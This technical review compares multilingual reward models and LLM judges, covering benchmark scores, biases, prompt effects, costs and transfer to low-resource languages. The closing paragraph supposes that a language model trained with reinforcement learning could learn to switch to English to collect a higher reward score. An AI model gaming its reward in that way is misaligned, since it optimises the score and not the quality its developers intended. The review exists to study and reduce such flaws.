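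The size of the improvement is uncertain. Other tables in the paper give DIBJudge a bias of 0.031, 0.147 and 0.142. The last of these used a different base model, Llama 3 8B, but that doesn't explain the difference between the others. The results by language also vary widely, as these averages for pairs with a deliberate error show:

| Test | Resources | Ordinary fine-tuning | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
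| Open-ended questions (Aya) | High | 0.103 | 0.043 |
| | Middle | 0.138 | 0.055 |
| | Low | 0.266 | 0.164 |
| Reading exercises (Belebele) | High | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| | Middle | 0.085 | 0.013 |
| | Low | 0.117 | 0.097 |
| Summaries (XL-Sum) | High | 0.086 | 0.022 |
| | Middle | 0.123 | 0.012 |
| | Low | 0.168 | 0.069 |

On all three tests, the proportional reduction is smallest in low-resource languages, where the problem is worst, and on the reading exercises it is only about a sixth in those languages. All these figures come from the team that designed the method, so a developer should wait for independent results or repeat the comparison before adding this much complexity to training.

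The measure can also mislead, because a judge could get a perfect score by always choosing the more natural text, even when that text is wrong. A developer who uses this test should therefore add pairs in which the natural version contains the error and the translated version is correct, and check that the judge chooses the correct version in both kinds of pair.

### Answer order and length

A judge that compares two answers may favour whichever comes first. Laskar and colleagues present every pair in both orders and measure the difference in accuracy. This reveals the bias only if the better answer is in the same position throughout the first run. If it comes first in half the items, a judge that always picks the first answer will score 50% in both runs, and the difference will be zero.

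It is safer to count the pairs on which the verdict changes when the responses are swapped. The developer should report this share for each language next to the accuracy averaged over both orders. Readers also need it to interpret the translationese measure, which discards these pairs. A bias of 0.10 means much less if the judge was consistent on only a third of the pairs. Scalar reward models don't need this check.

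To check for length bias, the developer can split the test pairs by whether the better answer is longer or shorter. If accuracy is 90% when it is longer and 70% when it is shorter, the judge or scalar reward model is probably relying on length. The two groups may differ in difficulty, so it helps to make the same comparison on the English originals. A larger gap in the target language suggests that the model relies more on length when it is less able to interpret the text.

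Lengths should be measured on the translated text, since translation may shorten one answer more than the other. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler measure, the correlation between an answer's length and its score. It was 0.553 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.314 with DIBJudge. But longer answers are sometimes better, so the right correlation isn't necessarily zero.

### Prompt wording

The wording and language of a judge's instructions can change its scores considerably. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) compared nine ways of prompting four open judges, with 27 to 72 billion parameters, in 27 languages, 18 of them low-resource. The judges mostly scored human-written reference answers from 1 to 5, and each judge scored the same answers under different prompts.

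Translating the instructions and rubric into the language of the answer raised Gemma 3's average score by 0.83 points and lowered Aya Expanse's by 0.32. In Yoruba, Aya's score fell by 2.16 points, more than half the scale. The two Qwen2.5 judges changed by 0.2 points or less on average.

Part of Gemma's increase may be because its starting score was unusually low. With the basic English prompt, it rated reference answers only 2.29 on average, while its scores with other prompts were similar to those of the other judges. Native speakers checked the translated prompts in only some of the languages, so bad translations could also account for some of the changes.

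Translating the instructions affected how well the judges' scores matched human ratings, as well as how high the scores were. On machine translations involving African languages, switching from English to translated instructions raised Gemma's correlation with human ratings from 0.41 to 0.46 but lowered Aya's from 0.33 to 0.22. Asking a judge to reason step by step made its scores the most consistent across languages, but did not reliably bring them closest to human ratings.

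A prompt that works for one judge is therefore a poor guide for another. Mehrabi and colleagues found that prompt rankings for translation tasks correlated moderately between judges in high-resource languages (0.46), but almost not at all in low-resource ones (0.04). Before testing, a developer should try two or three prompts for each judge on separate pairs in the target language, then fix one prompt per judge. Giving a new judge a carefully chosen prompt and an older one a default prompt would exaggerate the benefit of training.

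### Native tests and human labels

Translated tests are useful for comparing languages because the items have the same content in each. Native tests are better for comparing models within one language, but their items differ between languages, so a higher score in Korean than in Thai may only mean that the Korean items are easier. MM-Eval is the first choice for native testing where it covers the language, although its safety prompts are translated. HelpSteer3-Preference and MENLO can also provide human-labelled pairs if neither the reward model nor its teacher was trained on them.

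Most projects will still need their own small test set for each language, and about 300 pairs of answers is a practical size. The prompts should come from real users or from native speakers writing without an English source, and the answers should come from the language models that the reward model will score. Three native speakers can then choose the better answer in each pair without seeing each other's choices or the models' names.

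The developer should also record how often the speakers agree. If a typical speaker matches the majority choice of the others only 85% of the time, a reward model with 85% accuracy may be about as good as the labels allow. Pairs without a clear majority are better left out of the accuracy figure, but they are worth reading because they often show where the rubric is vague.

A test for translationese can use around 50 extra pairs. A native speaker rewrites each literal translation to sound natural without changing the content, and the reward model scores both versions. The test is small enough to repeat for each language, and it also works for scalar reward models. With 50 pairs, a model with no preference would usually choose the natural version between about 36 and 64% of the time, so only a result outside this range would suggest a preference.

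The main set of 300 pairs has a similar limit. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 4.5 points. If two models disagree on 60 of the pairs, the difference is likely to be real only if one leads by about 5 points or more. The set is large enough to catch a model that works only on translated text, but not to choose between two good ones. If a model leads on the translated tests and clearly loses on these pairs, the developer should trust the human labels.

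## Quality and cost against large proprietary judges

In published tests in languages other than English, the best small open judges score at least as high as the proprietary judges in the same comparisons. However, those proprietary models date from 2024 and 2025. Much of the open judges' quality comes from their base models, so the cost comparison also has to include the cheaper option of running a good open model without training it.

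### Scores on the two multilingual benchmarks

The table combines results from Pombal and colleagues, *mR3* and Zhang and colleagues.

| Judge | Kind | Date | M-RewardBench | MM-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | November 2024 version | 85.8 | 71.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Proprietary | 2025 | 88.1 | 77.5 |
| M-Prometheus 14B | Trained as a judge | April 2025 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3 14B | Open, untouched | 2025 | 88.5 | 84.3 |
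| GPT-OSS-120B | Open, untouched | 2025 | 89.1 | 85.0 |
| mR3 14B | Trained as a judge | October 2025 | 89.2 | 86.1 |
| DIBJudge 8B | Trained as a judge | March 2026 | 91.4 | 87.5 |

In April 2025, M-Prometheus 14B scored 6 points below GPT-4o on M-RewardBench and 5 points above it on MM-Eval. Six months later, mR3 14B scored higher than GPT-4o on both, by 3 and 14 points. It also scored 1.1 points above Gemini 2.5 Flash on M-RewardBench, but those two judges are best treated as level on that test, because the gap is close to the margin of error for an average over 23 languages and different teams measured the two scores.

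DIBJudge, which Zhang and colleagues designed to ignore traces of translation, scores 3.3 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on M-RewardBench. The same team ran both judges, which makes the comparison fairer, but nobody outside the team appears to have repeated it. The GPT-4o scores may also come from a single measurement. Zhang and colleagues describe theirs as averages over three runs, but the figures match those of Pombal and colleagues to two decimal places.

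The large leads on MM-Eval need more caution. Without further training, Qwen3 4B scores 80.1, 8 points above GPT-4o and almost 3 above Gemini 2.5 Flash. It would be surprising if a 4B model were the better judge in general. NVIDIA's 49B multilingual judge shows a similar pattern to Gemini, scoring 89.0 on M-RewardBench but only 76.3 on MM-Eval. MM-Eval may favour something Qwen3 models do well, such as spotting stray words from another language.

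The prompt and the scoring script can also change results by more than most of the gaps in the table. For Qwen2.5 14B without further training, Pombal and colleagues report 80.8 on M-RewardBench and 68.2 on MM-Eval, while *mR3* reports 77.2 and 78.0. A lead of a few points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better when the scores come from different studies.

GPT-4o also did worse than small judges at ranking translations of literary passages, as measured against human ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.39 for GPT-4o, 0.41 for M-Prometheus 3B and 0.48 for M-Prometheus 14B. Qwen2.5 14B without further training reached 0.31. M-Prometheus was trained to score translations, so the comparison is fair for a specialised judge but is not evidence about other tasks.

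There is much less evidence for scalar reward models. *CroCo* reports that one with 8 billion parameters, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored above the baselines published with M-RewardBench, which include 83.5 for GPT-4 Turbo. The GPT-4 Turbo score dates from 2024, when that model was already becoming outdated.

The main weakness of all these comparisons is that they use older proprietary models. No published study appears to compare a small multilingual reward model with a proprietary judge from 2026. A developer considering a current proprietary model has to run that comparison, ideally on pairs that native speakers have labelled.

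### How much training added

The next table compares trained judges with their own base models. Each row uses scores from a single study, so the conditions match.

| Judge | Base model | M-RewardBench, before → after | MM-Eval, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Prometheus 14B | Qwen2.5 14B | 80.8 → 79.5 | 68.2 → 77.3 |
| mR3 14B, older base | Qwen2.5 14B | 77.2 → 85.4 | 78.0 → 81.5 |
| mR3 14B | Qwen3 14B | 88.5 → 89.2 | 84.3 → 86.1 |
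| DIBJudge 4B | Qwen3 4B | 85.1 → 89.8 | 80.9 → 85.2 |
| DIBJudge 8B | Qwen3 8B | 86.1 → 91.4 | 82.2 → 87.5 |

Training Qwen3 14B into mR3 14B raised its score by less than 2 points on both M-RewardBench and MM-Eval. Before this training, Qwen3 14B already matched Gemini 2.5 Flash on M-RewardBench and scored well above it on MM-Eval, so most of mR3 14B's performance against proprietary judges comes from its base model.

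The same training added 8.2 points to the older Qwen2.5 14B on M-RewardBench. But before this training, Qwen3 14B already scored 11.3 points higher than Qwen2.5 14B, so switching to the newer model would have helped more than training the old one. A team that spends months on training should check for new base models before it finishes.

The result for M-Prometheus 14B is less certain. Compared with the base model's scores from *mR3* rather than those from Pombal and colleagues, M-Prometheus gains 2.3 points on M-RewardBench and loses 0.7 on MM-Eval. The original comparison is fairer because one team ran both models, but its 9-point gain on MM-Eval may partly reflect a prompt that suited the base model badly.

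DIBJudge shows the largest gain from training a recent base model. Zhang and colleagues trained it on the mR3 data, and in their runs the ordinary mR3 8B judge scored 88.6 on M-RewardBench and 85.3 on MM-Eval. About half of DIBJudge's improvement over Qwen3 8B therefore seems to come from the data and the rest from the new method. This split is approximate because the mR3 team updated all the weights, while Zhang and colleagues used LoRA.

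Training can also improve a judge's explanations, which accuracy doesn't measure. For *mR3*, 20 native speakers of 12 languages rated the judges' reasoning in those languages on a scale from 1 to 3. The trained 14B judge averaged 2.78 for factual correctness and 2.67 for logic, compared with 2.06 and 2.05 for the original Qwen3 14B. If local reviewers will read the explanations in their own language, better explanations are a stronger reason to train a judge than the small gain in accuracy.

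### Agreement with users' votes in 2024

Votes from ordinary users are a check that doesn't depend on how researchers built a benchmark. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024) uses 16,038 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people write a prompt and choose between answers from two unnamed models. About 45% of the prompts were in languages other than English. The table shows how often each evaluated model chose the same answer as the voter, excluding ties.

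| Model | Kind | All non-English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proprietary judge | 68.5 | 64.7 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o | Proprietary judge | 67.6 | 70.3 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Proprietary judge | 66.9 | 63.6 | 69.6 |
| Athene-RM-70B | Scalar | 67.9 | 69.5 | 65.8 |
| Athene-RM-8B | Scalar | 65.9 | 64.2 | 67.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 61.7 | 67.9 | 61.0 |
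| Length baseline | Favours the longer answer | 58.0 | 67.4 | 54.0 |

The percentages imply only about 190 votes each for Spanish and French, which gives a margin of error of almost 7 points either way. That is too large to rank the judges in either language. In Spanish, the length baseline even did better than Claude and Gemini.

The non-English column is more reliable because it covers thousands of votes. Athene-RM-8B was less than 3 points behind the best proprietary judge, while Skywork's model of the same size was almost 7 points behind. So in 2024 a small scalar reward model could come close to a proprietary judge, but not all of them did. Even the best judges disagreed with about a third of the votes. Part of that must be disagreement among voters, since only one person voted on each pair.

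Frick and colleagues also tested whether such scores predict how useful a reward model is. They used nine reward models to label answers from Llama 3.1 8B, trained a separate copy of the model with DPO on each set of labels, and collected 12,190 votes on the results. Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor of how well the trained copies did. Scores on the English RewardBench correlated negatively with the copies' performance.

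The reward model's size was also a poor predictor of the trained model's rating. The copy trained with Athene-RM-8B was rated 1209, close to the 1216 for the 70B version. The copy trained with NVIDIA's 340B reward model was rated 1172, slightly below the original Llama's 1178. The experiment covers one language model and nine reward models, none of them proprietary, but its results are a good reason not to pay for a few extra points on M-RewardBench, which is a translation of the same test.

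### Agreement with annotators in 2026

For a newer comparison in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged 2,205 pairs of answers in English, French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba. They chose the better answer in each pair, or called a tie, on each of relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Each language other than English has at most 20 prompts, so the averages across languages are more informative than the results for single languages.

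The main measure is macro-F1, the average of a judge's F1 scores on the three possible verdicts (first answer, second answer or tie). A judge therefore can't score well by always giving the most common verdict. The table shows seven of the 12 judges.

| Judge | Macro-F1, all criteria | Macro-F1, overall quality | Valid verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.4 | 49.1 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.8 | 49.8 | 99.9 |
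| Qwen3 32B | 46.5 | 51.0 | 95.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.3 | 47.7 | 99.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 34.8 | 48.1 | 99.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25.8 | 29.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.2 | 35.4 | 74.3 |

Qwen3 32B, an open model used without further training, matches GPT-5 across all criteria and has the highest score of the seven for overall quality. GPT-5 has higher plain accuracy (65.6% against 60.4%), but accuracy is a weak measure here because annotators called 95% of the safety comparisons ties, and a baseline that always gives the most common label reaches 66.0%.

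The two small models did badly, partly because about a quarter of their verdicts were missing or unreadable, a problem that fine-tuning usually fixes. Both models are old, and the 12 judges include no fine-tuned reward model, so these results don't show how mR3 or DIBJudge would compare with GPT-5. The results do support using a 32B open model in place of a proprietary judge, at least for verdicts on overall quality.

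A majority vote of the five best judges had a macro-F1 of 48.9, slightly below Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, so paying for several judges did not help. Mikhailov and colleagues also found self-preference in most of the related pairs they tested, with judges favouring answers from their own model family. A developer who compares GPT models with rivals should therefore not rely on a GPT judge.

### The price of a million comparisons

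The following example uses round prices for illustration. A developer should replace them with current prices and measured speeds.

Suppose a judge has to compare a million pairs of answers. Each comparison uses 1,500 input tokens: 200 for the instructions and rubric, 300 for the prompt and 500 for each of the two answers. The judge writes 300 output tokens per comparison. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input and output cost $3,000 each, or $6,000 in total. At $4 and $20, the total is $12,000.

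Some common choices change the bill considerably:

- Running each pair in both orders, to check for position bias, doubles it.
- A judge that reasons before answering can write far more than 300 tokens, and companies usually charge for reasoning as output. With 1,500 extra tokens per comparison, the lower price gives a total of $21,000.
- A verdict of about five tokens, with no explanation, reduces the total to $3,050.
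- A 50% discount for jobs that can wait, if the company offers one, halves the bill.

Verdicts without explanations are worth testing first, because Mikhailov and colleagues found that asking for an explanation didn't consistently improve agreement with people. They also found that judging each criterion in a separate call made little difference on average without explanations, and lowered macro-F1 for every judge with them. One call for all five criteria is therefore cheaper and no worse.

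We assume the small models run on an H100 GPU that costs $3 an hour. When it handles many comparisons at once, an 8B model on this GPU processes 20,000 input tokens a second and generates 5,000. A scalar reward model needs no rubric, but it processes the prompt once with each answer, for a total of 1,600 tokens per comparison.

| Model | Tokens written per comparison | GPU hours per million | Cost per million |
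|---|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar reward model | 0 | 22 | $67 |
| 8B judge, short explanation | 300 | 38 | $113 |
| 8B judge, long reasoning | 1,500 | 104 | $313 |
| Proprietary judge, lower price | 300 | – | $6,000 |
| Proprietary judge, higher price | 300 | – | $12,000 |

These speeds are plausible for a well-configured server, but long texts and poor settings can reduce them sharply. At a quarter of the assumed speeds, the reasoning judge would cost $1,250 per million comparisons, which is still about a fifth of the lower proprietary price.

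The costs in the table also apply only if the GPU is never idle. A team that needs answers at any time of day may have to rent it all month, which costs about $2,190 for 730 hours. The same money would buy 365,000 comparisons from the cheaper proprietary judge, so a small team with irregular demand may pay less by using the proprietary service.

### What the small model costs to build

Building the model adds a fixed cost. The estimate below is for one language and 100,000 translated preference pairs, with staff time at $80 an hour.

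| Item | Scalar reward model | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|
| Translation with an open 30B model, 33 GPU hours | $100 | $100 |
| Written judgements from an open teacher, 25 GPU hours | – | $75 |
| Training, including trial runs | $450 | $960 |
| Native speakers' check of 200 translated pairs | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Staff time, 160 or 240 hours | $12,800 | $19,200 |
| Total | $14,350 | $21,335 |

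The training estimate for the scalar model covers ten runs of 15 GPU hours each on the English pairs and their translations. The estimate for the judge covers five runs of 64 hours each, twice the time that *mR3* reports for 100,000 items. Translating the pairs with a proprietary model would cost about $1,600 at the lower price, instead of $100.

The cost of human checks comes from *PRIMEAPE*, where annotators earned an average of $25 an hour and spent 12 minutes on each pair, or $5 per pair. That time included writing reasons for five criteria, so a simple check should cost less, although the figure excludes management and recruitment. At the same rate, a test set of 300 pairs with three annotators each costs $4,500. The table omits this cost because a developer needs the same test set to check whether a proprietary judge works in the language.

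Staff time makes up about 90% of both totals, so doubling the price of GPU rental would hardly matter. The fixed cost would almost double if an engineer needed twice as long.

### The break-even volume

The small model becomes cheaper once its savings per comparison have paid for its fixed cost:

break-even volume = fixed cost / (proprietary cost per comparison − own cost per comparison)

At the lower proprietary price, the scalar reward model breaks even after about 2.4 million comparisons ($14,350 / ($0.006 − $0.000067)). The next table adds an off-the-shelf 14B model that reasons before giving its verdict. It needs no translation or training, only about 40 hours of staff time ($3,200), and costs roughly $550 per million comparisons to run.

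| Alternative to the proprietary judge | Break-even, lower price | Break-even, higher price |
|---|---|---|
| 8B scalar reward model | 2.4 million | 1.2 million |
| 8B reasoning judge | 3.8 million | 1.8 million |
| Untouched 14B model | 0.6 million | 0.3 million |

Qwen3 14B without further training breaks even much earlier and is about as accurate on the two benchmarks as the trained mR3 8B judge. Training an 8B judge instead costs about $18,000 more upfront and saves only about $235 per million comparisons, so recovering the difference would take more than 75 million comparisons. A scalar reward model would take about 23 million. Cost is therefore a good reason to stop using a proprietary judge, but rarely to train a small one. Better reasons to train are a clear gain in accuracy, a language that existing models handle badly without further training, or a need for very fast scoring.

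Workloads vary widely, and some are too small for the savings to justify training a reward model. In the DPO experiment by Frick and colleagues, each reward model scored 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, or 128,000 answers. At about 1,000 input and 300 output tokens per answer, a proprietary judge at the lower price would have cost about $640.

Reinforcement learning needs many more scores. A run of 1,000 steps, with 512 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, requires 8.2 million. The proprietary judge would cost about $41,000 and the scalar reward model less than $300, so the scalar model would pay for itself within one run.

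If an engineer spends one day a month updating and monitoring the finished model, that adds $7,680 a year and raises the scalar model's first-year break-even point from 2.4 to 3.7 million comparisons. A proprietary judge also requires some of this work, since someone has to repeat the tests whenever the company changes the model.

A second language costs much less than the first because much of the engineering can be reused. The translation, checks and extra training come to about $1,300. A team that needs five languages therefore has a stronger case for training its own model than the table suggests, provided one model works well in all of them.

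### Languages that need more tokens

Many languages need more tokens than English for the same content because the tokeniser (the program that divides text into tokens) has fewer whole words for them. If the prompt and answers take twice as many tokens, the input rises from 1,500 to 2,800 tokens, since the instructions and rubric stay in English. At the lower proprietary price, a million comparisons then cost $8,600 instead of $6,000, or $11,600 if the judge also writes its explanation in the target language.

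The scalar model's running cost also doubles, but only from $67 to $133. Even with more expensive translation and training, its break-even point falls to about 1.7 million comparisons. High token counts therefore favour the small model, unless its tokeniser needs many more tokens than the proprietary one for the same text. A developer can check this by running a few hundred texts through both tokenisers.

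### Terms of use

Many small judges, including M-Prometheus, mR3 and DIBJudge, still depend on proprietary models for part of their training data. This adds little to the cost, since 100,000 judgements with 1,500 input and 1,500 output tokens each would cost $1,800 at the lower price.

The legal conditions are a bigger concern. Companies that sell access to language models have commonly prohibited customers from using the output to develop competing models. It isn't always clear whether a reward model counts as a competing model, and the answer may depend on whether a company sells it or only uses it internally. Before generating data, a developer should read the current terms, keep a copy, and record which model produced each part of the dataset. A company planning to sell the reward model should also get legal advice.

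Licences can also restrict the use of test data. *PRIMEAPE* has a CC BY-NC 4.0 licence, which excludes commercial use, so a company should ask for permission before using it to choose a judge for a product.

The same restrictions may apply when a developer uses a proprietary judge directly. If the judge's verdicts determine which answers are marked as chosen for DPO training, the developer is training a language model on the judge's output.

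The safest approach is to use open models for translation, rubrics and written judgements, after checking their licences. GPT-OSS-120B, the teacher for mR3, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use. It is also a reasonable judge. Although it has almost nine times as many parameters as mR3 14B, it uses only about 5 billion of them for each token and fits on one 80 GB GPU. A developer who can run the teacher should include it in the cost comparison before training a smaller model to imitate it.

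## How far the training carries over to new languages

How well a reward model works in a new language depends mostly on whether the language appeared in the reward model's own training data or in the text used to pretrain its base model. Some languages, such as Korean, are usually missing from the reward model's data but common in the pretraining text. A few, such as Bodo, a language of north-east India, barely appear in either. Developers rarely know exactly what a base model was pretrained on, so they have to test the reward model in the new language.

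### Basque and Spanish

Zubiaga and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They trained three 8B models as judges on English, Spanish or Basque data, or on all three, and tested each judge in all three languages. The base models were Llama 3.1, its Basque version Latxa, and a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. The table gives the average correlation with the gold scores on RECON, the in-domain test.

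| Training data | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.602 | 0.468 | 0.567 |
| English | 0.840 | 0.663 | 0.636 |
| Spanish | 0.767 | 0.771 | 0.671 |
| Basque | 0.755 | 0.757 | 0.724 |
| All three | 0.793 | 0.785 | 0.766 |

On average, training in any one language improved results in the other two. English data alone raised the Basque correlation from 0.567 to 0.636, Basque data raised it to 0.724, and the mixture raised it most, to 0.766, but with the drop in English already mentioned.

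Two details make these gains less certain. The average for the untrained models covers only Latxa and Llama, while the other averages cover all three models. For Latxa and Llama alone, English training raised the Basque correlation to 0.661. The mixture also has three times as many items as each single-language set, so some of its advantage may come from longer training.

Latxa and Llama also behaved very differently on the Basque test:

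| Training data | Latxa 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.745 | 0.388 |
| English | 0.765 | 0.556 |
| Spanish | 0.754 | 0.649 |
| Basque | 0.761 | 0.683 |
| All three | 0.805 | 0.732 |

For Latxa, which was already strong in Basque, the choice of a single training language made no real difference. With 500 test items, a correlation of about 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.04, much larger than the gaps between Latxa's three single-language results. Llama was much weaker in Basque, and its correlation was 0.127 higher after training on Basque instead of English. Judging data in the target language therefore seems to matter most when the base model is weak in that language. The exact figures are uncertain because, as noted earlier, the study's tables don't always agree.

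English training can also make a judge worse in another language. Llama's correlation on the Spanish test fell from 0.669 without training to 0.447 after English training, and its typical error grew to about two points on the five-point scale. Basque training raised the correlation to 0.747, slightly above the 0.740 from Spanish training. The other two models, however, reached about 0.77 in Spanish after English training.

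Doddapaneni and colleagues' English-trained judge had a similar problem in Hindi. This is another reason to train a judge on at least one language besides English, even if users won't write in that language.

Zubiaga and colleagues also tested existing judges that had not been trained on Basque judging data. M-Prometheus had a correlation of 0.689 in Basque, compared with 0.588 for the English-trained Prometheus 2 and 0.700 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Its training languages may explain only part of its lead over Prometheus 2, because it also has a newer base model. M-Prometheus's scores were further from the gold scores than GPT-5.2's, with a mean squared error of 1.41 against 0.90. Latxa 8B, trained on all three languages, did better than M-Prometheus on both measures, with a correlation of 0.805 and a mean squared error of 0.89.

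### Korean, which most base models know

Son, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, tested how well English-trained reward models work in Korean. For their test, KUDGE, they wrote 90 prompts, mostly about Korean culture, and collected answers from 31 language models. Two annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers then made 818 pairs, each with one answer scored above 3 and one scored 2 or less.

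Three 8B scalar reward models trained only on English data chose the better answer in 88 to 90% of these pairs, about as often as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (89%) and GPT-4o (88%). A 27B model of the same kind reached 81%. But the two answers in each pair differed widely in quality, so the result doesn't show how well the models judge answers of similar quality.

English training also helped judges that give scores. Prometheus 2 8x7B came within half a point of the average human score on 46% of the answers, compared with 23% for its base model. Both models failed to give a valid verdict about a fifth of the time, so the gain didn't come only from learning the format. The 7B version improved by a similar amount, but its base model failed to give a valid verdict 64% of the time, so learning the format probably explains much of that gain.

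Another part of KUDGE has school and college science questions in both languages. Four scalar reward models averaged 76% in Korean and 77% in English. Four open judges with more than 70 billion parameters averaged 71% and 78%, so the larger models scored further below their English average in Korean.

Son and colleagues also found that a model's score on the English RewardBench was a better predictor of how well it judges Korean than its results on tests of Korean language and knowledge. The analysis covers at most 20 models, nearly all of which could already handle Korean to some degree, so it supports choosing a good English judge for a well-covered language, but not for one that the model can barely read.

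Two of the scalar reward models that had done so well on ordinary pairs did poorly on factual errors. An annotator planted false statements in good Korean answers, and the researchers kept 54 that three reviewers had confirmed as wrong. Claude chose the original answer 69% of the time and GPT-4o 67%, while the two reward models chose it 43% and 39% of the time. With 54 pairs, guessing would usually give between 37% and 63%, so there is no evidence that these two models detected the errors.

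When the judges scored the altered answers one at a time, Claude and GPT-4o each identified the error in only 9 of 54. Between them, they caught one of the 34 single-word changes. The researchers planted no errors in English answers, so these models may be just as bad at spotting false statements in English.

### Languages absent from broader training

M-Prometheus offers some evidence about languages outside a multilingual training set. Pombal and colleagues trained it on general judging data in six languages and translation-scoring data involving another six, then tested it in 30. The remaining 18 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Swahili, appeared in neither set of training data.

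Training on a language did not guarantee improvement in it. The 14B judge got worse on Chinese chat items even though it was trained on Chinese, and it improved greatly on safety items in Arabic, which was not in its training data. In these two cases the kind of item mattered more than the language, but they are extremes and not a fair sample of all 30 languages.

The comparison between three and five training languages is also inconclusive. Adding Greek and Hindi slightly improved results on both multilingual benchmarks but lowered the average win rate in the best-of-30 test, even though Hindi was one of the three test languages. The average doesn't show whether selection in Hindi got better or worse.

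Training a recent base model on English alone may not improve its judgments in other languages. R3 8B, the English-trained judge in *mR3*, scored 85.9 on M-RewardBench and 80.0 on MM-Eval, slightly below its base model, Qwen3 8B, on both. However, R3's training didn't improve its English accuracy either, so the weak result can't be attributed to language alone.

Human raters in *mR3* favoured the trained 14B judge's reasoning over its base model's and described it as more fluent and concise. The ratings covered some languages that were absent from the judge's training data.

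These ratings measure the quality of the explanation, not how often the verdict matched what speakers of the language would prefer, and a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong verdict. The averages also combine languages inside and outside the training data, so they can't show how much quality drops in the unseen ones. The 20 raters covered 12 languages, fewer than two per language on average. The result suggests that the reasoning remains readable in new languages, but a developer still has to test the verdicts.

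### Bodo and Santali, which most models barely know

The results are much worse for languages with very little text. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested two open scalar reward models in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. In one example, a user asks how to hotwire a car. The 8B model scored the safe answer higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored the harmful answer higher (−2.45, against −3.64 for the safe one).

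The researchers propose putting solved examples in the prompt. This requires no change to the reward model's weights, but it does require training a retriever, a small model that finds suitable examples. RELIC works as follows:

1. Collect about 1,000 answers in the target language, each labelled good or bad. They don't have to come in pairs. Also collect 5,000 labelled answers in each better-resourced language, such as Hindi or Bengali.
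2. Use an existing multilingual model to turn the texts into vectors, and choose the better-resourced languages whose average vectors are closest to the target language's.
3. For each target-language answer, find the 25 most similar good examples and the 25 most similar bad ones in a chosen language. Combine them into 25 × 25 = 625 pairs of one good and one bad example.
4. Place each pair in the prompt in turn and let the reward model score the target-language answer. The best pair is the one that gives a good answer its highest score or a bad answer its lowest.
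5. Train the retriever to rank that pair first. If s is the similarity between the answer and a pair, the loss is −ln(e^s of the best pair / sum of e^s over all 625 pairs).
6. To score a new answer, retrieve the top-ranked examples, label them as positive or negative in the prompt, and run the reward model once. The experiments used up to eight.

The table shows the 8B reward model's accuracy without examples and with RELIC. Each test had 700 pairs.

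| Language | Safety (PKU-SafeRLHF) | Conversation (HH-RLHF) | Question answering (WebGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodo | 54.3 → 64.3 | 50.3 → 62.9 | 51.7 → 57.9 |
| Santali | 43.8 → 67.9 | 61.0 → 66.3 | 45.9 → 60.3 |
| Manipuri | 47.9 → 62.8 | 59.3 → 68.3 | 48.9 → 62.5 |
| Odia | 62.5 → 77.7 | 50.1 → 67.4 | 53.2 → 65.9 |

Without examples, the model often scored close to chance. RELIC improved every result, usually by well over the margin of error of about 3.5 points. The choice of examples mattered too. On the safety test, a retriever trained only to find relevant examples in the target language averaged 57.8% over the four languages. Adding examples from better-resourced languages raised this to 64.1%, and training on contrasting pairs as well raised it to 68.1%.

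Even so, a reward model that is wrong on about a third of pairs is a poor basis for training a language model. The method also takes more computation than it first appears to. Scoring 625 pairs for each of 1,000 answers requires 625,000 runs of the reward model for each better-resourced language, and every later score requires a much longer prompt.

The source of the gain is also unclear. The retriever selects examples separately for each of the two answers being compared, so their scores come from different prompts. It was trained on 1,000 labelled answers to select examples that raise the scores of good answers and lower those of bad ones, so it may itself have learned to recognise good answers. Ghosal and colleagues didn't try fine-tuning the reward model on the same 1,000 answers, or translating the answers into English and scoring the translations. Both are simpler, so it makes sense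 for a developer to try them first.

All three tests were translated from English, and the researchers say they checked the translations by hand. The tests therefore measure whether the reward model can apply English preferences to Bodo text, but not whether its judgments match what Bodo speakers prefer.

### The same answer in another language

A reward model can be accurate within each language and still score the same answer differently across languages. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested for this by taking 100 questions about everyday cultural knowledge in each of ten languages, translating the answers into all ten, and scoring every version against the original prompt. An ideal reward model would give all versions of an answer about the same score.

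Consistency was measured as e^(−k × difference), where the difference is the gap between a model's scores in the prompt's language and in another language. A larger k penalises gaps more. With k = 1, a gap of 0.5 gives 0.61 and a gap of 2 gives 0.14. Consistency varied widely between the five scalar reward models and with the language of the prompt. The most accurate models were generally more consistent, but none treated all the languages equally, and two favoured English.

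A fixed bonus for English does no harm when all the candidate answers are in Korean. It becomes a problem when some are in Korean and others in English, because the reward model may choose an English answer for its language rather than its quality. In reinforcement learning, a language model could learn to switch to English to get a higher score.

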